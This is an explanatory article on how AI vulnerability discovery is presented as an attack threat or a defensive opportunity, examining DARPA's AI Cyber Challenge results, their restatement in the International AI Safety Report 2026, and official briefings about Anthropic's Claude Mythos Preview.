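# AI vulnerability discovery presented as an attack threat and as a defensive opportunity

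## How a software flaw leads to an attack or a repair, and what framing is

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow, such as exposing private files or shutting down a machine. Skilled people have searched for vulnerabilities for decades, some to repair them and some to break in. AI systems now find large numbers of them in widely used software and help repair them.

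Two results recur in the public debate about AI vulnerability discovery. In 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. Both results reached governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications, whose failure would seriously harm a country. Some of what they heard was threat framing, which presents a discovery result chiefly as evidence of what attackers can or will do, and some was opportunity framing, which presents it chiefly as evidence of what defenders can repair. Knowing what happens to a flaw after someone finds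 it helps in judging either framing.

### From a flaw to a repair

In an invented example, a handful of volunteers maintain a free piece of code that unpacks compressed files. Thousands of products contain it, including a shop's web server, a hospital's records system and a water company's control software. The code has a mistake that nobody has noticed for eleven years. A certain kind of damaged file crashes the program, and a skilled person could probably do worse. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maintainers do not yet know about it.

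Suppose a researcher runs an AI system over the code and finds the flaw. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lays out the fairly standard steps that should follow. It comes from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988. The researcher first confirms that the flaw is real, usually with a proof of vulnerability, such as an input that crashes the program but isn't a usable attack. She then reports it privately to the maintainers, or to a coordinator if the case needs one. The maintainers check the report and decide how urgent it is relative to their other work. They write and test a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, then release it and publish a notice. Finally, everyone who runs the code has to install the new version, because the patch doesn't protect them until they do.

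Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a set time or once a fix exists. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that the flaw is kept secret because knowledge of it can strengthen attackers when the people running the software have no way to deal with it. The flaw stops being a zero-day when the maintainers read the report, though it may be weeks before anyone is safer.

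Different people do these jobs. The researcher can't install anything at the water company, which usually can't write the patch itself. So an AI system that finds flaws ten times faster leaves more of them waiting to be patched. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects roughly this. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

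### From the same flaw to an attack

Suppose a criminal finds the same mistake, before or after the researcher does. Independently finding a vulnerability that someone else already knows about is called rediscovery. Discovery is the only step the criminal and the researcher share. After that, the researcher needs people to write, release and install a fix, while the criminal needs several things that she can skip.

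An attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to cause harm or gain access. Being able to crash the program is far from having an exploit. The attacker also needs a reachable target that runs the vulnerable code. After breaking in, they often have to move from the first machine to the one that matters before they can steal records, demand a ransom or shut down pumps.

Until recently, people had to do most of this by hand. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained attackers, not of vulnerable targets, limited the number of attacks. They cite a 2017 estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If Murphy and Stone are right, a longer list of known flaws adds little harm by itself, because attackers already had more openings than they could use. Reducing the work needed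 to write exploits and carry out intrusions would add a great deal of harm, and they expect AI to do this.

The defender also has to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker can use any that remain. But a program that never changes contains a finite number of flaws. Murphy and Stone, following a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, say that extra effort helps the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker will probably find something the defender missed, but helps the defender when both invest heavily, because the defender may find every flaw.

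Murphy and Stone list some things this simple model leaves out. Some attacks need several exploits at once. Programs also keep changing, and each change, including a bug fix, can introduce new flaws. Their larger objection is that the model assumes defenders will invest in security. Many organisations run old software, have few security staff and don't respond until after an attack, so it matters little to them that heavy investment would favour defence.

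### What attackers learn from a patch, and why some operators install it late

When a patch is released, anyone who studies the change to the code can work out where the flaw was. An attacker who never found the mistake in the unpacking code can then learn of it from the patch and use it against everyone who has not yet updated.

This problem is much older than AI. In February 2006, *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warned that attackers often took a new patch apart within days or even hours, which made the period just after a release particularly dangerous. It also noted that most major attacks had struck known vulnerabilities that already had patches. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued new patching rules for federal agencies in June 2026, it cited the shrinking time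 for repairs and AI's effect on the volume of flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The water company doesn't install the patch the same afternoon, partly for reasons that apply to any organisation. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, describe a trade-off in which testing a patch carefully before installing it reduces the risk that it breaks something but gives attackers more time. Staff may also have more urgent patches to install, or the supplier may have stopped supporting the product, in which case no patch will arrive.

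Other reasons are particular to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A treatment works runs continuously, so operators must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, according to NIST's 2023 guide to securing such systems. The vendor and the operator both need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. Many plants run operating systems that their makers no longer patch. Industrial components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers. Some operators depend on a single vendor and can lose its support if they add security software without its approval.

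Operators in this setting have a safety reason to delay updates. NIST says that a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable there, and a bad update at a water works could do some of the same damage as an attack. The British guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to update by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. An operator who has to wait can reduce the risk in the meantime, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature or isolating the machine from the rest of the network.

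A criminal who broke in before the company installed the patch may well still be inside afterward. CISA's directive therefore tells agencies to check, before patching a system, whether and how someone compromised it, The Record reported.

### Two kinds of framing

A speaker can choose which facts about a software flaw to describe. One official can describe the AI system that found it, another the patch, and a third the water company that hasn't installed the patch. This choice is called framing, which Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. Threat framing usually presents the attacker as the problem, and the remedy may be restricted access or faster defences. Opportunity framing treats the stock of old flaws as the problem and proposes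 paying for people and tools to fix them.

Researchers use the word for two different things, though, and only one of them is common in this debate.

Equivalency framing presents the same fact through logically identical statements that emphasize different aspects of it. If maintainers have patched 140 of 1,000 reported flaws, "14% fixed" and "86% unfixed" are the same claim, so it should make no difference which one an official reads.

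Framing can make a large difference to what people choose. In the classic demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option, A, and 28% chose the gamble.

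A separate group of 155 people read the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D. Programme C is the same as A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D is the same as B. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal of preference among university faculty and physicians.

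Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life (or dollar) counts for a little less than the one before. Square roots can illustrate this effect. The square root of 200 is about 14, while a third of the square root of 600 is about 8, so saving 200 lives for certain feels better than the gamble. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the values become negative. A certain loss of 400 feels like minus 20 and the gamble like two-thirds of minus 24.5, or about minus 16, so the gamble hurts less. The wording changes people's preference by shifting the reference point. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size.

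The same article describes another result that is closer to software security. People preferred a hypothetical vaccine described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains to one described as effective in half of cases, though each cut the chance of disease from 20% to 10%. Similarly, people may respond more favorably to a defender who announces the complete removal of one type of flaw than to one who has halved the total risk in some other way, even if the protection is equal. This extrapolates from a vaccine study that was unpublished when Tversky and Kahneman described it.

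Emphasis framing draws attention to one true part of a subject rather than another. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether it is presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A rally can raise both issues, but they are separate considerations, and a listener who is told about one can't deduce the other from it.

Entman used the disease problem to illustrate his account of selection and omission, but this blurs the difference between two kinds of framing. A reader told that 200 of 600 people will be saved can work out that the other 400 will die. Emphasis framing leaves out information that the reader has to find elsewhere.

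Suppose an AI system finds 200 vulnerabilities in widely used programs. Its developers report every flaw privately and build working exploits for 10 of them in a laboratory, and the maintainers patch 60. A news report could accurately say "AI builds ten working exploits, and 140 flaws remain open" or "AI finds 200 hidden flaws, and maintainers have already fixed 60". Someone who hears only the first statement might not learn about the laboratory setting or the private reporting, while someone who hears only the second might assume that the 60 patches are protecting people, when perhaps hardly anyone has installed them.

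Most presentations of the DARPA and Anthropic results are of this kind. Using threat or opportunity framing doesn't prove that a speaker is dishonest, since any short account of a long result has to leave most of it out. It doesn't prove that the audience was influenced either. Entman warned that a frame may have no effect on its audience, because what people notice also depends on what they already believe. Finding out whether officials decide differently after one version or the other requires experiments and evidence from the policy record.

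### Three tests for a pair of presentations

When two accounts of an AI discovery result seem to conflict, the first thing to check is whether they describe the same result. If they don't, the disagreement may have nothing to do with framing. The accounts may concern different versions of a system, different software or different dates. One may count 200 warnings from an AI system, while the other counts only confirmed vulnerabilities. A fix rate (the share of vulnerabilities that maintainers have patched) is also hard to interpret without the total number of vulnerabilities.

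If two accounts describe the same result, the next test is to compare what each leaves out, using the path from flaw to repair or attack as a checklist. An account that presents the result as an opportunity may cover the release of a patch but not its installation. An account that presents it as a threat may cover the exploit but leave out the target, the attacker's access to it and the defenders. Every account omits trivial details, so an omission matters only if the missing step would change a reasonable reader's mind about what to do.

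The last test is whether anyone changed the result when repeating it. Someone may call a proof of vulnerability an exploit, or change "86% unfixed" to "86% open to attack", which is a different claim because some unfixed flaws may be useless to an attacker. They may also leave out a condition and report a success in a laboratory with no defenders as a success against a bank. These are errors of fact, and a speaker can't excuse them as a choice of emphasis.

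## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: one result in a defence announcement and in a risk report

DARPA designed the AI Cyber Challenge to help defenders and ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The competing cyber reasoning systems worked on open-source software, the freely reusable code inside much of the world's critical infrastructure. Forty-two teams competed, seven reached the final, and DARPA announced the results at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025. Six months later, an international report on AI risk included an altered version of one percentage from the final.

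### How the final worked

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, based on the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. One co-author, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team, and several others work for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest.

The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language models. The systems searched real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws, including the data-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the Java logging library Log4j. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones without copying them, so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. A few were genuine flaws that nobody had yet reported.

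Systems had to search a project's whole code for 33 of the planted flaws. The other 30 came with a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed input into the software under test. A proof of vulnerability had to work through one of these harnesses, but systems never had to build an exploit. In DARPA's previous contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, systems attacked their opponents' software and defended their own.

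"Patching is worth more than finding," wrote the programme manager, Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, his slides for the award ceremony. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could earn 4 more by correctly linking the two, which saves a developer the trouble of working out which patch goes with which crash. So a system that found a flaw, repaired it and linked the results could earn 12 points, and one that only found it could earn 2. (There were also points for judging whether bug reports sent out by the organisers were correct.)

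The points for a proof or patch fell over time, to half their full value at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through the allotted period earned three-quarters of its value, or 4.5 points. Inaccurate submissions also lowered a team's score. The organisers multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the accurate share of a team's submissions. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, a team with 50% lost about 6% of its score, and a team with 40% lost about 13%. The third-placed team, Theori, would have come second without this accuracy penalty.

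These rules strongly affected the ranking. Team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws but finished sixth of seven because a bug in its patch-submission software left it with hardly any patches.

### The results and the correction

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws, one of which the software's maintainers had discovered and fixed in parallel. The systems produced 11 patches for real flaws. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and the teams spent about $152 per competition task.

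DARPA had to correct the percentages. Carney's slides gave the number of planted flaws as 70, but DARPA later added an editor's note to its announcement saying that the contest administrator had reviewed the total and found 63.

| Result for all seven systems together | Number | Share of 70 (first count) | Share of 63 (corrected count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

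The note doesn't explain the error. Zhang and colleagues exclude five challenges that had no harnesses and were not scored. The seven extra flaws may have been in those challenges, but this is a guess.

The corrected page still contains a mistake. It says the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", up from 25% at the semifinal in 2024. The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they identified.

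The slip affects the comparison with the semifinal. According to Carney, the semifinal systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). They therefore patched 68% of the flaws they found. In the final, that share rose to 80%, a much smaller improvement than the rise from 25% to 68% in the share of all planted flaws patched. Most of the progress between the two rounds came from finding more flaws, even though DARPA emphasised fixing them. The targets and rules also changed between rounds, so neither comparison is like for like.

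In Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a set of linked results, so it isn't the price of a repaired flaw. DARPA compares it with bug bounties, the payments that companies make to outsiders who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure overstates the cost of a patch, because seven systems duplicated much of the work and the money also paid for the discovery of real flaws. Neither figure includes the two years that people spent building the systems.

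In these results, "patched" means that a system wrote a patch that passed the contest's tests. Repairing a planted flaw protected nobody, since no one outside the contest was running the altered code. The real flaws matter more in practice, and the systems did less well on them. All 11 patches for real flaws that DARPA announced were for Java software. The systems also found six real flaws in software written in C, another common programming language, but patched none of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12 of them, or 48%. Most of the real flaws in Java made a program run out of memory or a similar resource. That can be serious for a service that has to stay up, but it is much less serious than an intruder taking control of it.

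### How DARPA presented the result

In its headline, DARPA called the contest a "pivotal inflection point for cyber defense". Its director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". He also mentioned that adversaries were using AI to amplify their exploits, which the announcement presented as the reason for hurrying.

At the conference, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H said the tools could help to make ransomware attacks on hospitals "a thing of the past", according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition at DEF CON* (2025). Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. A patch written in 45 minutes could help prevent these attacks, but only after maintainers have reviewed and released it and hospitals have installed it. The contest did not measure any of those steps.

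The announcement has a reasonable basis for presenting AI vulnerability discovery as a defensive opportunity. The scoring rewarded repair, the organisers chose projects for their importance to infrastructure and health care, and the announcement included the patching results alongside the discoveries. But it moves too quickly from a tested patch to a safer hospital. It also says little about how the systems failed, which matters to anyone considering using one.

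Kim was more cautious about crediting AI for the success. He told The Record that his team had combined language models with traditional software analysis, and that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go".

### The same result under malicious use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to give policymakers a shared summary of the evidence on AI. It appeared in February, shortly before a summit of governments in India. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel that advised them. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It gives three different versions of the DARPA result, all under malicious use.

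The risk report's executive summary states that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". (An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps.) The box of key information at the start of the section on cyberattacks states that the agent found 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software" at "one premier cyber competition", placing it "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". The section's main text names DARPA's contest and is more accurate: "One AI system autonomously identified 77% of the vulnerabilities introduced by the competition organisers". It adds that the system also found some unintended flaws, and that competitors had access to conventional security tools.

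All three versions credit a single system with what seven systems did together. According to Zhang and colleagues, the winning team submitted 43 accurate proofs of vulnerability, more than any other team. Even if all 43 concerned planted flaws, the winner found at most 61% of the 70 flaws in the first count, or 68% of the 63 in the corrected one, so no single system found 54. This would matter when estimating what an attacker could do with one of these systems, although an attacker with enough money could run several, since DARPA arranged for all seven to become public.

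The two short versions also leave out that the organisers had planted the flaws. "Vulnerabilities in real software" isn't exactly false, because curl and Wireshark are real, but a reader will probably take it to mean that AI can find about three-quarters of the flaws in the software people use. Nobody could measure that, because nobody knows how many flaws such software contains. The organisers could calculate a percentage only because they had a list of the ones they planted.

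All three versions omit the patches. A policymaker who read any of them would learn that AI had found most of the flaws in a contest, but not that the same systems had patched four-fifths of the flaws they found. This omission is emphasis framing, and it passes the test of importance because the patches affect whether a policymaker should fear such systems or fund them.

The 77% figure understates the result. It comes from DARPA's first count, which DARPA later corrected to 86%. DARPA's note has no date, so it's unclear whether the correction came in time for the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

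### A ranking from another contest

The "top 5%" can't come from DARPA's final, which had seven teams, all running autonomous systems. It matches a contest that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, held in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. AI agents and human teams competed for 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles, each by recovering a hidden string of text known as a flag (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

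Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one puzzle, and all but six of those were human. The best AI agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved a puzzle. It solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, or 95%, so the 77% can't have come from this contest either.

The puzzles had little in common with DARPA's tasks. They covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), and did not involve searching widely used software for flaws or repairing it. Contestants could solve them on their own computers without contacting any other machine. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty so that an earlier agent of theirs would solve about half. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who developed the winning agent, give the same account of the contest in *CAI* and note that their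 agent was active for only three hours. Petrov and Volkov mention DARPA's contest in a footnote as having a different focus, on defence.

They ran a harder test a week later, at an annual Hack The Box event with 8,129 registered teams. About two-thirds of the puzzles required contestants to interact with other machines, as a real intruder would. The best AI agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th, ahead of about nine in ten registered teams. The drop from 95% of puzzles solved in the first test to 32% in this one shows how much such results depend on the choice of task.

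The safety report's citations help explain how the mistake may have arisen. For the 77% in the main text, Bengio and colleagues cite DARPA's announcement and a paper by the winning team. They cite Petrov and Volkov elsewhere in the same section, for other points. The key-information box has no citations. Somebody most likely combined the two results while shortening the section, since "over 400 (mostly human) teams" exactly fits the contest Petrov and Volkov describe and does not fit DARPA's at all.

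The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), repeats the ranking but omits the percentage. Under a heading about criminals using AI in cyberattacks, it states that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major competition. This is true of the Palisade contest, but the preceding sentence is about AI finding vulnerabilities that criminals can exploit, so a reader would naturally assume that the competition had tested this ability. The office reissued the release two days later with an added link and quotation but did not change the claim. No erratum to the report itself has come to light, and its entry in a public repository of papers shows only version 1.

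At least one outlet apparently attached the ranking in the report's box to the contest named in its main text, as a careful reader might. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026) told its legal technology readers that a single agent had found 77% of the planted flaws in DARPA's final and that this put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the German news site heise online, reported that the scientists considered AI's ability to find vulnerabilities particularly alarming.

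Bengio and colleagues' conclusions are more balanced than their use of this example. They write in the executive summary that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI, and explain in the main text that defenders can use the same abilities to find and patch flaws first. They also warn that results from controlled settings reveal little about real attacks, and that success at analysing source code doesn't reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see. The second warning applies to DARPA's contest, where every system had the source code. But the worst errors are in the executive summary and the key-information box, the parts a busy official is most likely to read.

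### How much of the discovery was new

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by fuzzing, an automated testing method that both attackers and defenders already had. Fuzzing sends a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail. The team ran a standard fuzzer for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and counted a flaw as findable if any of three runs found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%.

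The researchers ran the tool only on the harnesses that led to flaws, whereas the contestants had to divide their computing power among as many as 55 harnesses in a single project. The organisers had also made some of the flaws easy to find so that they could test patching on them. Even so, the result weakens both presentations, because a tool that needs no language model could do much of what looked like a new danger in the safety report or a new defence in DARPA's announcement.

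The contest systems found 54 flaws. The fuzzer missed 22 of them, 8 in C and 14 in Java, which implies that it could find the other 32. Zhang and colleagues credit the 22 mainly to language models. Random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file or spreadsheet, for example, but a model can read the code, work out which format the program accepts and write a file that reaches the faulty part. The system from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain is good evidence for this, because it used only basic fuzzing and language models and still found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

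This was a real advance, with limits. In 15 of the 22 cases the system was examining a recent change, which gave it a hint about where to look. Some flaws were beyond every system, including two in curl that required exact cryptographic calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong.

Reliability affected the ranking more than ingenuity did. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran reliably using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. The winner's lead is therefore a poor measure of how much better its AI was.

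### How good the patches were

The case for a defensive opportunity depends on correct patches, but a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI tools a correct proof of vulnerability and the crash record for each planted flaw. One tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a simple agent made for patching. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The researchers checked automatically that the repaired program compiled, no longer crashed and passed its functional tests. Two people then reviewed each patch that passed.

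Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of them (38%). The other tool's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the reviewers rejected those for 26 (46%). Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. One patch to an image library removed the crash but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong.

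The two tools were not contestants, and today's models are far stronger, so these failure rates are poor evidence about current systems. They do show that the automatic checks were too weak to distinguish good patches from bad ones. The contest relied on similar checks. Its organisers ran functional tests and tried each patch against every relevant proof that any team had submitted. This is a demanding test of whether the crash is gone, but Zhang and colleagues note that the contest did not evaluate whether patches were correct in a fuller sense. A maintainer might therefore have accepted fewer than 43 patches.

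Among the teams, Shellphish scored 100% for accuracy on 11 patches, the winning team 84% on 37, and Fuzzing Brain 23% on 60. These rates aren't comparable with the results of the human review, because the organisers also counted redundant patches as inaccurate. The contest systems' one clear advantage over the two laboratory tools was that they repaired 16 flaws that neither tool could.

The organisers planted seven flaws in Apache POI, a Java library that other programs use to read Microsoft Office files. Several teams found flaws there, but none produced a valid patch for any of the seven, partly because the winning team's system failed to run on POI at all. Even with the correct proofs, the two laboratory tools produced valid repairs for only three. Had the flaws been real, POI's maintainers would have received accurate reports but had to write every repair themselves.

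## Claude Mythos Preview: how officials, lawmakers and operators were briefed

DARPA's contest systems worked mostly on flaws the organisers had planted. The vulnerabilities Anthropic reported on 7 April 2026 were in software in use, and maintainers had patched almost none of them. Over the next two months, bank chiefs, water utilities, public bodies in California and members of Congress heard about these findings, mostly from people relying on Anthropic's own account.

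### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic published two texts that day. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement for general readers, the company wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access for defensive work, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

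The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. It also donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws maintainers had fixed.

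The credits buy Anthropic's own product, and partners can use them to write patches as well as to find flaws. The donations are money that open-source maintainers can use to pay people, and they total one twenty-fifth of the credits' value.

Anthropic used both framings in neighbouring paragraphs of the announcement. It warned that without safeguards these abilities could make cyberattacks far more frequent and destructive, then wrote that "there is reason for optimism" because the same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws. It asked other AI companies to help set standards, and governments to assess the risks and help the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI.

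The other text, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), was a long technical post for security specialists. It called the model a "watershed moment" for security but also gave several facts that would make a reader of the announcement more cautious.

Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, which the post attributes to the length of Anthropic's checking process. To avoid flooding maintainers, Anthropic was paying contractors to check each serious report before sending it on. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports so far and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of severe flaws is largely a projection from that sample, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't be certain of the severity of the unreviewed flaws.

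The two texts also describe one flaw differently. The announcement showcases three examples, including a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Automated tools had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it. According to the technical post, the same flaw is not of critical severity and would be hard to turn into an exploit. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first shows how good the model is at finding flaws, and a general reader could easily take it as a sign of danger too.

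Carlini and colleagues also told specialists that they expected defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, but that attackers might gain in the short term if AI companies released models like Mythos carelessly. Specialists also received advice that anyone could follow without access to Mythos, such as searching for flaws with models already on sale, installing updates faster, and planning for serious flaws in products that nobody supports any more.

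### Private warnings before the launch

Some officials had heard about the model earlier. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The article was about a "looming cyber nightmare" and called the model "a hacker's dream weapon". It advised companies to keep staff from using unsupervised AI agents near sensitive information. It didn't mention using the model to fix vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had not yet announced Glasswing.

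The forecast for a particular year is a stronger claim than the one in the April announcement, where Anthropic gave no year and said the danger depended on missing safeguards. The evidence for it is also weaker, since Axios did not name its sources and Anthropic has not published what it told officials. By 16 April, SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) was nevertheless repeating the private warning as fact, without mentioning Axios.

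The evidence that briefings took place is better. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Officials therefore probably heard the model described as both a threat and a defensive opportunity, though how much they heard of each is unknown. In public, Clark emphasised defence. At a conference in April, he said that important organisations would use the model "to find vulnerabilities", and he played down the idea that it was a "special model" (Fortune, 2026).

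About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report carried in The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* adds that a White House briefing on Mythos had worried Vance, and that he told the companies, "We all need to work together on this." This call, too, is known only from press reports.

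### The meeting with bank chiefs

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg reported the meeting two days later in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Its unnamed sources said the officials wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions.

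JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon couldn't attend. His was the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, although heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reported that US banks were testing the model that week. In Anthropic's announcement, JPMorgan's security chief, Pat Opet, called the project an "opportunity" to evaluate AI tools for defence, ASIS International reported.

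Accounts of the meeting conflict. Bloomberg placed it at the Treasury's headquarters, while American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* placed it at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that Bessent had brought the bankers "over to the Treasury". His remark supports Bloomberg on the location but doesn't settle whether Anthropic was there. The meeting's urgency is also in some doubt, because the bankers were already in Washington for another event and American Banker's source said that "there was no rush to Washington".

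The Treasury described the meeting in much milder terms than the headlines did. According to *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*, a Treasury spokesperson told PYMNTS that Bessent had called it to begin a coordinated approach to rapid developments in AI, and that more meetings would follow. Hassett was blunter, saying the two officials "went through the cyber risks". He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that condition and presents the restriction as the company's own decision, to last until there are better safeguards.

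A later article, PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*, adds that the officials told the banks to take Mythos seriously and to use it to find holes in their own defences. If this is right, the bankers heard about the opportunity as well as the threat, and the many headlines that used the word "warned" covered only part of the meeting. Neither department has released an agenda, slides or minutes, so there's no way to check what the officials left out.

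In his next public comments, a television interview on 3 May, Bessent described "a step change" in the power of one model. Asked whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should." He did not mention any specific measures that banks or the government were taking.

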